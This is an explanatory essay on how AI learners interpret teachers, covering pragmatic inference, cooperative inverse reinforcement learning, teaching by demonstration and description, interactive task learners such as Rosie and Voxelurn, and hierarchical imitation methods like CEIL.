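X is the object, "M" is the word Alice sends, and M is the fact the word states. The sign ∝ means that Bob scales the results so that they add up to 1. He then takes into account that Alice picked the word that would make him most confident of the right object:

Pₖ₊₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises Pₖ(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

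Each update begins again from the literal meaning P₀, so that Bob does not count the same evidence twice.

| Word | Literal meaning | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | Red triangle 50%, red circle 50% | Red triangle 50%, red circle 50% | Red triangle |
| "circle" | Red circle 50%, blue circle 50% | Red circle | Red circle |
| "blue" | Blue circle | Blue circle | Blue circle |

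In the first update, Bob works out what Alice would say to someone who took her literally. If she had the blue circle, she would say "blue", which identifies it with certainty, so "circle" must mean the red circle. "Red" is still ambiguous, because at this stage "red" and "circle" are equally good words for the red circle. In the second update, "circle" has become the better word for the red circle, which leaves "red" for the triangle. A third update doesn't change how Bob interprets any of the words.

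Alice and Bob could also settle on a worse arrangement that satisfies the same rule. Suppose both take "circle" to mean the blue circle, while "red" could mean either red object. Alice then has no reason to say "circle" when she has the red circle, because Bob would misunderstand her. Wentworth acknowledges that many arrangements can satisfy the rule, and his procedure selects one by starting from the literal meanings. The procedure works only if Alice reasons the way Bob thinks she does.

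Real people often don't think that far ahead. Suppose Alice assumes Bob will take her literally, and tosses a coin to choose between "red" and "circle" when she has the red circle. Then when she says "red", she has the triangle two-thirds of the time and the red circle one-third. After two updates, Bob would be certain she had the triangle. Wentworth therefore wants an AI system to use a realistic model of how people choose their words instead of assuming a perfect speaker.

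### Teaching through actions

An instructor can also choose actions to inform the robot. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person the robot watches is simply doing the task well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The shared reward also keeps the robot from adopting the human's desires as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee.

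In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to maximise her immediate reward will conclude that θ is below 0.5. With no other information, it will act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. So by giving up 0.02, she gains 4.1 from the robot. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

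Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator that chose its route to teach the robot visited both rewarding areas. Over the 500 rewards, the robot did better on every measure after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

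People do something similar without being told how. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked participants to move through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. White tiles were always safe, but each of the other three colours could either be safe or lose them points. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half just did the task, while the others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them.

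People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over a safe tile. On average, the teaching group revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

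Well-chosen examples can help a learner that doesn't know it is being taught. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case in which a learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1, with every number below it labelled negative and every number above it positive. The learner needs about 1,000 random examples to find the threshold to within 0.001, but a teacher who knows the answer needs only two, one just below the threshold and one just above.

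But the teacher has to know how the learner learns. If the learner fits a line through the origin and shrinks its estimate of the slope toward zero, a single correct example will leave the slope too small. The teacher would have to exaggerate the example by the right amount to correct for this.

A learner that does recognise teaching can get more out of a demonstration. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on special meaning when demonstrator and learner both understand that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. Without that understanding, the learner might mistake a loop over the same tile for an error.

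### When to instruct and when to describe

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a teacher's instructions, which tell the learner what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. These descriptions are about the world, whereas the ones in ILIAD were about what the learner had just done.

They compare instructions and descriptions in a game where a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Each patch has three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. A green mushroom is worth 2 points and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 point and stripes subtract 1, while red and solid colouring make no difference. An instruction names one of the nine kinds of mushroom. A tourist who takes the instruction literally picks at random if that kind isn't there. A description gives the value of one feature, such as blue.

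The best message depends on the horizon H, which is the number of patches where the tourist will use the advice. The guide can see only the first. The average value of a message per patch is

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the first patch and U_future is the expected reward in a random later one. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). Under their model of a literal listener, three possible messages would give these expected totals:

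| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 11.2 |

The message about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but about three-quarters of later patches have at least one. Across all 84 possible starting patches, Sumers and colleagues likewise found that instructions worked better when the learner was closely supervised, and descriptions when it had to act alone for longer.

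People then played the guide in an experiment. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks advised 28 tourists each. Each tourist was visiting one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, and 96 of the 99 participants used both.

The researchers gave these messages to several simulated listeners and measured how many points each would average in future patches, out of a possible 1.75. A literal listener averaged 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which inferred the values that would have led the guide to choose the message, averaged 0.93 when it knew how many patches the guide had in mind. Two pragmatic listeners that each assumed a fixed number of patches averaged 0.83 and 0.91. The best listener averaged 0.94 by inferring both the values and the number of patches. It could infer the number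 because an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking only about the current patch, while a description suggests that the guide is also thinking about later ones.

Most of the improvement came from instructions. "Pick the spotted red one" literally refers to only one kind of mushroom, but a pragmatic listener can infer something about the value of its features from the guide's choice. Participants also tended to describe features truthfully even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. The model did not predict this tendency, and a listener that accounted for it could infer more from each description.

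In this simple setting, the listener already knew what every word meant, received only one message, and never had to plan a sequence of actions. How well language works also depends on whether teacher and learner perceive their surroundings in the same way. *Show or Tell?* found that differences in perception hurt teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstration was less likely to convey nuance.

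### When the person is not teaching

A learner that assumes it is being taught may read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. When both are allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot uses each equally often, but a person who wants to teach it always walks on the grass. If the robot assumes it is being taught, it may therefore see someone walk on the pavement and wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

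Suppose a robot first thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, and then sees someone use the pavement. The chance falls to one in three if the robot assumes the person is just walking, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. So if the person was just walking, a robot that assumed they were teaching has ruled out something that is true a third of the time.

Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where human and robot share the same payoff. Let H₀ be a person who is just doing the task and H₁ one who is teaching. R₀ is a literal robot, which assumes that the person is H₀, and R₁ is a pragmatic robot, which assumes H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

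U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because H₁'s teaching helps the literal robot, or at least does not harm it.

In theory, then, the pragmatic robot should still do better when people really are teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. The literal robot did slightly better even there, though the difference was not statistically significant.

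Part of the reason may be that people who are asked to teach don't always behave like the model of a teacher. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

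A more accurate model of people would not necessarily fix the problem. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with nine observations and two models of human behaviour. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the second does, but it gives the true set of goals a lower probability (1/8, compared with 4/27). A designer who chose the model that better predicted behaviour would get a robot that was worse at inferring goals.

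Milli and Dragan also tried letting the robot treat people as a mixture of teachers and non-teachers, but its accuracy did not improve. Sumers and colleagues' best listener did benefit from inferring what kind of speaker it had. The results may differ because instructions and descriptions are easy to tell apart, whereas a detour across coloured tiles may or may not be meant to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, possibly by keeping them simple.

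Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that literal robots have a more serious problem, because they can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either shape A or shape B. They have stacked two blocks so far. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

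Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out thinking there is a 25% chance of that. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the chance of A rises to 40%. That is still less than half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B, so the person can't get A with either move.

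A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for a class of games in which a single action can reveal the goal. They also argue that pragmatic reasoning gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

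Milli and Dragan's result still stands. Someone who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will now get A. A pragmatic robot suits people who know how it interprets them, but a literal one may be safer with other people.

Researchers have also made this kind of game practical in much larger worlds. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an AI assistant helped people build structures in a Minecraft-based environment without being told what they were building. Participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The method still requires a model that predicts how people will respond to the assistant.

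### Starting close enough

Wentworth writes that a communication prior "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment". Designers would still need a good enough model of how people communicate, and a way to refer to human values that the system can use. They would also have to make sure that the system's goals survive when it builds a successor. He considers referring to human values the biggest obstacle.

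Wentworth hopes this approach would make AI systems tolerant of small errors. A system could treat its own source code as a message from its programmers. If the code contained a minor bug, the system could work out what they had probably meant and correct itself. Wentworth calls the starting points from which this would succeed a basin of convergence. A system that starts outside it might "correct" itself towards something nobody wanted. A system that can revise more of its own assumptions also has fewer fixed ones to rely on.

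The post does not establish how large this basin is. Wentworth proposes studying simple models to find out which errors matter most. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot lost its expected advantage with real teachers. Mistakes about who was teaching could explain only part of the loss, so errors that a designer has not identified can matter too.

### What language models infer

Language models can fill in unstated details without a designer writing down a rule such as Wentworth's. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested three models released in 2025 on instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asked for three blue blocks and then for a stack of "two blocks", which a listener would naturally assume are also blue. When the speaker left out details only where the natural assumption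 was correct, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%.

A second speaker was less careful, and the same assumption was correct for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. The models received feedback after every structure, so they could learn which speaker to trust. In a scored version of the task, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly earned 5 points overall, so guessing was better only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right. The best strategy was to guess with the first speaker and ask the second.

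When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, the models were less confident about the second speaker's incomplete instructions, so they could recognise that a teacher was unreliable. But they did not use this well when they could ask questions. They either asked too many, regardless of who was speaking, or guessed when they should have asked.

Unstated requirements are harder to infer when they are not limited to a missing colour. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with hidden requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy or avoiding irreversible damage. The agents could discover these requirements by exploring a simulated environment. The best model satisfied them in only 48.3% of the scenarios.

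Explicitly inferring the user's intent seems to help a little. In *AURA* (2026), an agent that did this scored 0.804 out of 1 for meeting needs that users had implied but not stated. A similar agent that skipped this step scored 0.733, and one that answered only the literal question scored 0.223. A small language model assigned these scores. In a further test, inferring intent raised the score by 0.163 when the prompt included worked examples, but by only 0.035 without them, a gain that could easily have been chance.

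Improvements of this kind may not carry over to other models. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing information, varying both the model and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its actions). The same harness change could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

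## Defining new terms with terms already shared

A learner can work out what a teacher left unsaid only if it knows the words the teacher used. A robot that has never heard a family's name for its Sunday table setting needs an explanation in words it already knows. The family can then use that name to explain new names, such as the name for its birthday setting, which is the Sunday setting with candles.

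### A lesson with Rosie

Rosie, an interactive task learner from the University of Michigan, learns new words this way. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes a version that uses a robotic arm to move foam blocks around a table. Parts of the table stand for a pantry, a stove and a garbage bin, and a computer simulates what they do. For example, a block on the stove becomes "cooked" when Rosie turns the stove on.

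If the teacher types "Store the red cylinder" and Rosie knows neither "red" nor "store", it replies that it does not know "red" and asks for examples. The teacher shows it red blocks, and Rosie learns which part of the colour spectrum the word covers. Laird, Mohan and colleagues write in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that Rosie starts an exchange like this whenever it meets a new word.

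Rosie then looks in its memory for a goal that goes with "store", finds none, and asks for one. The teacher answers that the red cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie connects these words to the block it sees and to the pantry on the table, and stores the goal as two conditions:

in(o, pantry) and closed(pantry)

Here o stands for whatever object the command names. The teacher named the red cylinder in the command, so Rosie treats it as something that can change between commands. The pantry came up only in the explanation, so Rosie treats it as a fixed part of what "store" means. If the teacher later says "Store the blue triangle", Rosie already knows the goal.

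Rosie still needs a way to reach the goal. It can predict the effect of each of its actions, so it simulates sequences of them before it moves. "Store" takes four actions: open the pantry, pick up the block, put it down inside, and close the pantry. When Mohan and Laird let Rosie search four actions ahead, it found a solution without asking for any steps. With no search, it had to ask what to do next until the teacher had dictated the whole procedure. Searching further ahead saves the teacher work but takes much more computing. If 10 actions were possible at every point, there would be 10,000 sequences of four actions and 100 million of eight.

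After a lesson with dictated steps, Rosie reviews what happened, uses its predictions to work out why each step helped, and keeps only the conditions that mattered. Under one of the resulting rules, Rosie should close the pantry if it is open and the object is inside. The rule does not include the locations of the other blocks, so it also works when they are somewhere else.

Rosie therefore needs few lessons. Mohan and Laird taught it the verb "place", which can combine with objects, relations and locations to form 128 commands. After six attempts at randomly chosen commands, Rosie needed only one interaction per attempt, the command itself. These figures come from a simulation, though a sample of the same lessons also worked on the real arm.

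Each new term can help define others. The teacher can explain "serve" as cooking something and placing it on the table, and if Rosie has not yet learned "cook", it learns that first. When Mohan and Laird taught Rosie seven tasks in a row, it needed fewer interactions for the later tasks if it remembered the earlier ones.

### Showing the goal instead of describing it

Some goals are tedious to put into words. Kirk, Mininger and Laird (2016), in *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations*, report that describing the goal of the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, to Rosie took 69 words. They therefore let the teacher set up the finished state on the table. Rosie compares it with the starting state, guesses which differences make up the goal, and states its guess in simple English.

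In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of blocks to another location without putting a larger block on a smaller one. Rosie's first guess at the goal included the large block being on the blue location, along with two relations the goal did not need. It left out the medium block being on the large one and the small block being on the medium one, because both had been true at the start. The teacher corrected the guess with three short instructions: to ignore "below", to ignore "larger than", and to attend to the blocks.

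A single example of a finished tower fits many goals, as did the coin at the end of every CoinRun level. Here the teacher could correct the mistake at once because Rosie had stated its guess in words they both knew. Mohan, Kirk and colleagues (2012) point out in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* that a teacher can also check what Rosie knows by questioning it.

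### What the learner needs beforehand

Rosie needed built-in abilities to learn "store", and Laird and colleagues list what its designers programmed in advance. Rosie can already perform its primitive actions and predict their effects, represent an object's colour, size and shape, and recognise basic spatial relations. It can also parse English sentences, converse with a teacher and search for a plan. "Red" names part of a colour space that Rosie already had, and "store" combines movements it could already make. A definition cannot teach Rosie to stir a pot if no combination of its primitive actions can do it.

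Rosie also depends on its designers to keep its surroundings stable enough, and its perception accurate enough, that it does not have to reason about whether it has seen or moved something correctly. Under these conditions, it has learned more than forty simple games and puzzles, as well as tasks such as cooking and delivering objects.

The kind of goal Mohan and Laird used must also describe a state in which the task is finished, so it excludes tasks such as patrolling. *SIL* (2025), a system for people and agents that adapt to each other, taught an agent that "patrol now" means moving between the corridor and the kitchen.

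Other systems have applied the same idea to software. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, found that people often use vague concepts when they instruct a phone agent, especially in conditions such as "if traffic is bad". Their agent, PUMICE, asks about the unclear concept, then about anything unclear in the answer, until the user has explained everything in words or shown it in an app.

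Rosie can only ask when it encounters an unknown verb, but language models can nearly always produce some output. The models tested in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tended to act too soon on ambiguous requests. They recovered the intended task only 22–32% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

### From simple advice to harder advice

Rosie's designers wrote its rules for using a definition by hand. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, trained neural networks to understand advice instead, beginning with advice that is easy to follow. Their method has four stages:

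1. The learner gets simple advice at every step, such as which direction to go, and a reward for following it. It learns what the advice means by reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher guides the learner through tasks with this simple advice. The system also records what harder advice would have applied at each moment, such as "Open the blue door". The learner then practises taking the same actions with only the harder advice to go on.
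3. The teacher uses the harder advice to coach the learner through a new task. A second policy learns to imitate the successful attempts without seeing any advice.
4. The second policy does the task with no teacher.

In the second stage, the simple advice serves as a definition. The learner works out what "Open the blue door" means from the moves it can already make when told to.

Watkins and colleagues tested the method in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls, and in two kinds of maze, one where the learner was a moving point and one where it was a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Learning the harder advice directly from rewards was often slow, and it barely worked for some kinds of advice in the ant maze. Learning it by building on simple advice was much faster.

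They measured supervision by counting each piece of advice, demonstrated action and reward as one unit. On four new point mazes, their best form of advice needed 8 times fewer units than demonstrations and over 20 times fewer than frequent rewards, even including the units spent teaching the learner to understand advice. Over those four mazes, advice saved more units than that teaching used. In the ant maze, reaching that point might take many more tasks than the three they tried.

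The unit count treats a typed sentence and a single reward as equal effort, which they admit is unrealistic. So they also had researchers at Berkeley coach the agents for 30 minutes. In BabyAI, the coached agents did slightly worse than agents that had learned from 30 minutes of demonstrations. In the ant maze, where people could not give demonstrations, coaching did about as well as a program that supplied thousands more rewards. Each condition had only two or three runs.

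Learners that misunderstood advice also stopped improving too early. With a million rewards, reinforcement learning eventually reached near-perfect performance in two of the ant mazes, while the coached learner levelled off below that. Learners can misunderstand advice when certain words and situations always occur together. If a door is in front of the learner every time it hears "open the door", it may respond to the door and ignore the words.

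### A community that defines its own commands

In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) let a group of people build a vocabulary together. Users of their system, Voxelurn, build structures out of coloured cubes by typing commands. The system starts with a programming language of fewer than 100 grammar rules. When a user types something it cannot interpret, it prompts them for a definition, and if the definition contains another unknown phrase, it prompts them to define that too.

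One user's definition of "add palm tree" had three parts:

- "Brown trunk height 3" meant adding a brown cube on top three times.
- "Go to top of tree" meant selecting the highest brown cube.
- "Add leaves here" meant selecting all the sides and adding green.

Voxelurn can also generalise from a definition. If a user explains "add red top times 3" as repeating "add red top" three times, the system replaces the colour, the direction and the number with slots. It can then interpret "add blue left times 5".

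A definition gives the system far more information than a choice between finished structures would. The box around the palm tree has 36 positions, each with about 10 possible colours, so there are about 10³⁶ possible structures. Picking one would take about 120 yes-or-no answers, and the system still would not have learned how to make the tree taller.

Over three days, 42 people built structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, which any of them could use. Defined commands made up 72.9% of the commands that users accepted, and 85.9% of the last 10,000.

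Some of that shift was just abbreviation, such as typing "l" for "select left", much as conversation partners shorten phrases they use often. But the programs the system ran also grew longer relative to what people typed, so people were using higher-level commands too. Wang and colleagues encouraged people to define terms by paying bonuses to those whose definitions others used, and everyone had first passed a test on the original language. People without that incentive or training might have defined fewer terms.

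*Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) applied the idea to robots and got a more modest result. On average, participants used 54 original commands and 51 defined ones, most of which other people had defined. Two participants, who probably had little programming experience, defined very little and spelled out the steps instead, using 183 and 112 original commands.

### Stored skills in current robots

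In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes the program for a robotic arm, and a person watches and corrects it in ordinary words, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system, ARCHITECT, turns each correction into a skill, which is a short written rule or a piece of code. It puts every stored skill in the model's context before the model writes the next program.

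Six people used it for two tasks, placing a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. When the robot could reuse skills from the first task, the average number of requests for human help fell from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial, and three of the six people did not have to correct anything. In another comparison, where nobody could correct the robot during the second task, it failed for all six people without the stored skills and succeeded for four with the skills.

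Both failures involved people who had given only one correction in the first task. Chen and colleagues explain that the robot's choice of grip was partly luck. If it happened to grip the cup well, nobody corrected it, so the library contained nothing that helped when it gripped the box badly. A teacher who comments only on mistakes leaves out whatever the learner got right by chance. With six participants and two similar tasks, the study cannot show how far the skills would carry over to different work.

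*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) builds a library of skills without asking for definitions or corrections. In a simulated care home, a language model writes a robot program for each request and a second model checks it. An algorithm then finds action sequences that recur in the accepted programs and saves them as skills. A language model names and describes each skill, for example as "hand object to user".

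They compared this with a plain language model in a study of 12 people who had little or no experience of programming or robotics:

| Task | Success, plain model | Success, SkillComposer | Messages, plain model | Messages, SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% | 92% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% | 92% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed the person | 75% | 67% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Eleven of the 12 people preferred SkillComposer, though the differences in their usability ratings were not statistically significant.

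Most of the advantage probably came from the second model that checked the programs, which the plain version lacked. In separate tests of multi-step tasks with a person, the plain model succeeded 2% of the time. Its success rate rose to 4% with stored skills, 98% with the checker, and 100% with both. The skills did roughly halve the length of the programs, from 10.4 function calls to 5.5. In the user study, each person sent SkillComposer only about nine messages, so it had little to build skills from. Nothing rewarded the model for using a skill instead of writing out the steps.

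### How definitions go wrong

A mistake in one definition can spread to others that use it, as the palm tree shows. "Go to top of tree" selects the highest brown cube, so if someone builds a palm tree beside a taller brown tower, the leaves may appear on the tower. If another user has defined "beach" with several palm trees, the beach will have the same fault, and that user may never have seen the definition that caused it. Voxelurn can avoid this by interpreting the command within the tree alone, and it learned to favour that kind of interpretation.

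Small error rates add up as more layers of terms are defined using earlier ones. Suppose a term is defined using three others, and each of those is defined using three more. The first term then depends on 13 definitions, counting its own. If each definition has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 13 will be right only about half the time.

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem when they let people redefine words in the original language. Once "red" could mean several colours, the ambiguity spread uncontrollably through other commands. The researchers then kept the meanings of the original words fixed, so that users could always fall back on them. They also made users settle ambiguities before saving a definition, such as whether "move forward" meant moving a cube or only moving the selection.

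In 2014, Rosie's designers, Mohan and Laird, assumed that the teacher never made mistakes, and they listed recovery from wrong lessons as future work. Even a correct lesson could mislead Rosie, because it applied "store" to every object in the same way and could not learn that eggs and rice belong in different places. More recent systems for teaching by conversation put more emphasis on repair, with clarifying questions, confirmations and an undo function, according to *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*.

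The way a learner stores its terms determines how far a correction carries. If the definition of "beach" refers to "add palm tree", correcting "add palm tree" also corrects "beach". If the learner copied the steps for adding a palm tree when it learned "beach", the old mistake stays in "beach" until someone finds it.

Two people can also disagree about a word without either being wrong. One person in a house may use "store" for the pantry and another for the fridge. Voxelurn handled such disagreements by offering several interpretations and learning whose definitions each user tended to accept. Some pairs of users were well matched and others were not. The system gave the lowest weight to a person who defined many very short commands, which made it less likely to choose that person's definitions.

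This worked partly because users could look at a proposed structure and reject it before anything happened. They couldn't do that with a robot that had already put the eggs in the pantry. Giving each person a separate vocabulary would avoid the conflict but lose much of the benefit, since participants in the 2018 robot study mostly used commands that someone else had defined.

A skill can also record the teacher's steps without their purpose. SkillComposer saves a sequence because it recurs, and the saved steps include no test of whether they achieved anything. If a robot drops the cylinder on the way to the pantry, a fixed sequence of open, pick up, put down and close will still end with the robot closing an empty pantry. Rosie would detect that the cylinder was not inside and keep working toward the goal. A good name may help a language model guess a skill's purpose, but another model chooses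 that name based on how it interprets the programs and the users' requests.

Some tasks have to be stored as steps. Laird and colleagues give the example of a four-layer key lime cake, which few people could define precisely enough to work out the recipe. The learner then has to assume that it reached the goal if it followed the procedure. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem for simpler tasks by having Rosie perform the steps it is told, look at what its actions changed, and infer which of those changes were the goal.

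For language-model agents, an easier remedy may be to label groups of steps with their purpose. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this on 43 tasks with vague descriptions. Agents completed 76.7% of the tasks without a demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of actions, and 90.7% when the same actions were grouped under labelled subgoals, a gain of two tasks over the plain list. Demonstrations did not help on tasks with precise descriptions.

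## A learner that names its intentions and saves its teacher effort

A learner and a teacher who share names for tasks of different sizes still have to decide which names to use. A robot laying a birthday table could announce that it will lay the table, light the candles or pick up a fork. Announcing the whole job saves the teacher time only if the robot can do it.

In CEIL (Communication-Efficient Interactive Learning), the learner makes this choice itself, and its training rewards it for announcing larger tasks once it can manage them. Zheng and colleagues released the method as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it that year at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, as *Progressively Efficient Communication* (Nguyen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). CEIL extends hierarchical imitation learning, in which a teacher can correct a learner's choice of subtask as well as its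 individual movements.

### Hierarchical imitation learning

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of leaving a building. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as "go to the elevator", "take the elevator down" or "walk out". A separate low-level policy for each subtask then chooses primitive actions until the subtask is over. Their version of DAgger for this kind of learner saves the teacher work by asking for detailed corrections only where they are needed:

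1. The learner attempts the whole task, and the teacher checks only whether it succeeded. If it did, the teacher gives no more feedback.
2. If it failed, the teacher names the right subtask at each point where the learner had to choose one.
3. The teacher goes through the learner's subtasks in order, checking whether each one succeeded, and stops if the learner chose the wrong subtask.
4. If the learner chose the right subtask but failed at it, the teacher labels the correct primitive actions for that subtask and stops there.

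Suppose a task has 10 subtasks of 10 moves each, and each label or check takes the teacher one unit of effort. After a failed attempt, ordinary DAgger needs 100 action labels, or 100 units. The hierarchical version needs at most 10 subtask labels, 10 checks and 10 action labels, or 30 units. Both totals leave out the check on the whole task, which the teacher must make every time. Le and colleagues show that for tasks that divide evenly like this, the saving grows with the square root of the task's length.

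The test mazes had 16 rooms and lava to avoid, and the shortest route took at least 45 moves. The subtasks were to enter the next room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target. The learner came close to 100% success in under 1,000 episodes, with only a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger needed. It asked for most of those labels early in training. Once it could cross a room reliably, most of the feedback it needed was about which room to enter.

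In another version, the learner picks up the low-level movements by reinforcement learning, so the teacher doesn't have to know how to do them. Le and colleagues used this version for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which ordinary reinforcement learning often scores zero. The teacher listed four subgoals, such as getting the key, and supplied simple programs to detect when the learner had reached each one. A teacher who understood the room could have done this without being able to play the game. *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later added active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about, to further reduce the effort the expert spends on feedback.

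The learner in this framework has exactly two levels, and its training does not encourage it to choose one large subtask over several small ones. CEIL allows any number of levels and encourages the learner to prefer larger subtasks.

### A "bake pork" episode

At every step, CEIL's policy chooses one of three kinds of action based on the state of the world and the learner's current intention. The learner can state another intention as the next part of its plan, execute the current intention by moving around in the world, or drop the current intention. The teacher replies with the correct choice if the learner states or drops an intention, and with a score if it executes one.

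The learner keeps its unfinished intentions in a stack. A newly stated intention goes on top and becomes the current one. Executing or dropping an intention removes it, and the one below becomes current. The episode ends when the stack is empty.

Each reply from the teacher has a price. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues charged the learner 0.01 for a reply to a correct statement, 0.05 for a reply to a wrong one and 0.20 for a score. Here is an illustrative episode without mistakes:

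| Step | Current intention | Learner's action | Teacher's reply | Stack afterwards, top last | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bake pork | States "get coal" | Confirms | Bake pork, get coal | 0.01 |
| 2 | Get coal | States "make stone pickaxe" | Confirms | Bake pork, get coal, make stone pickaxe | 0.01 |
| 3 | Make stone pickaxe | Executes it | Score | Bake pork, get coal | 0.20 |
| 4 | Get coal | Executes it | Score | Bake pork | 0.20 |
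| 5 | Bake pork | States "hit pig" | Confirms | Bake pork, hit pig | 0.01 |
| 6 | Hit pig | Executes it | Score | Bake pork | 0.20 |
| 7 | Bake pork | Executes it | Score | Empty | 0.20 |

The total for the whole episode is 0.83. If the learner could already get coal without planning the pickaxe separately, it could skip steps 2 and 3, and the total would fall to 0.62. If it had mastered the whole task, it could execute "bake pork" at once, and the total would be 0.20. It must do this in the final test, when it has no teacher.

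The learner states only the first part of its plan, "get coal", rather than "get coal, then hit pig". That way, the teacher can correct a bad start before hearing a plan that depends on it.

If the learner had said "get iron" in step 1, the teacher might have replied "get coal". In the published algorithm, the learner would still put "get iron" on the stack and carry on. The correction affects its policy only when training resumes after the episode. DAgger works the same way when the learner keeps control.

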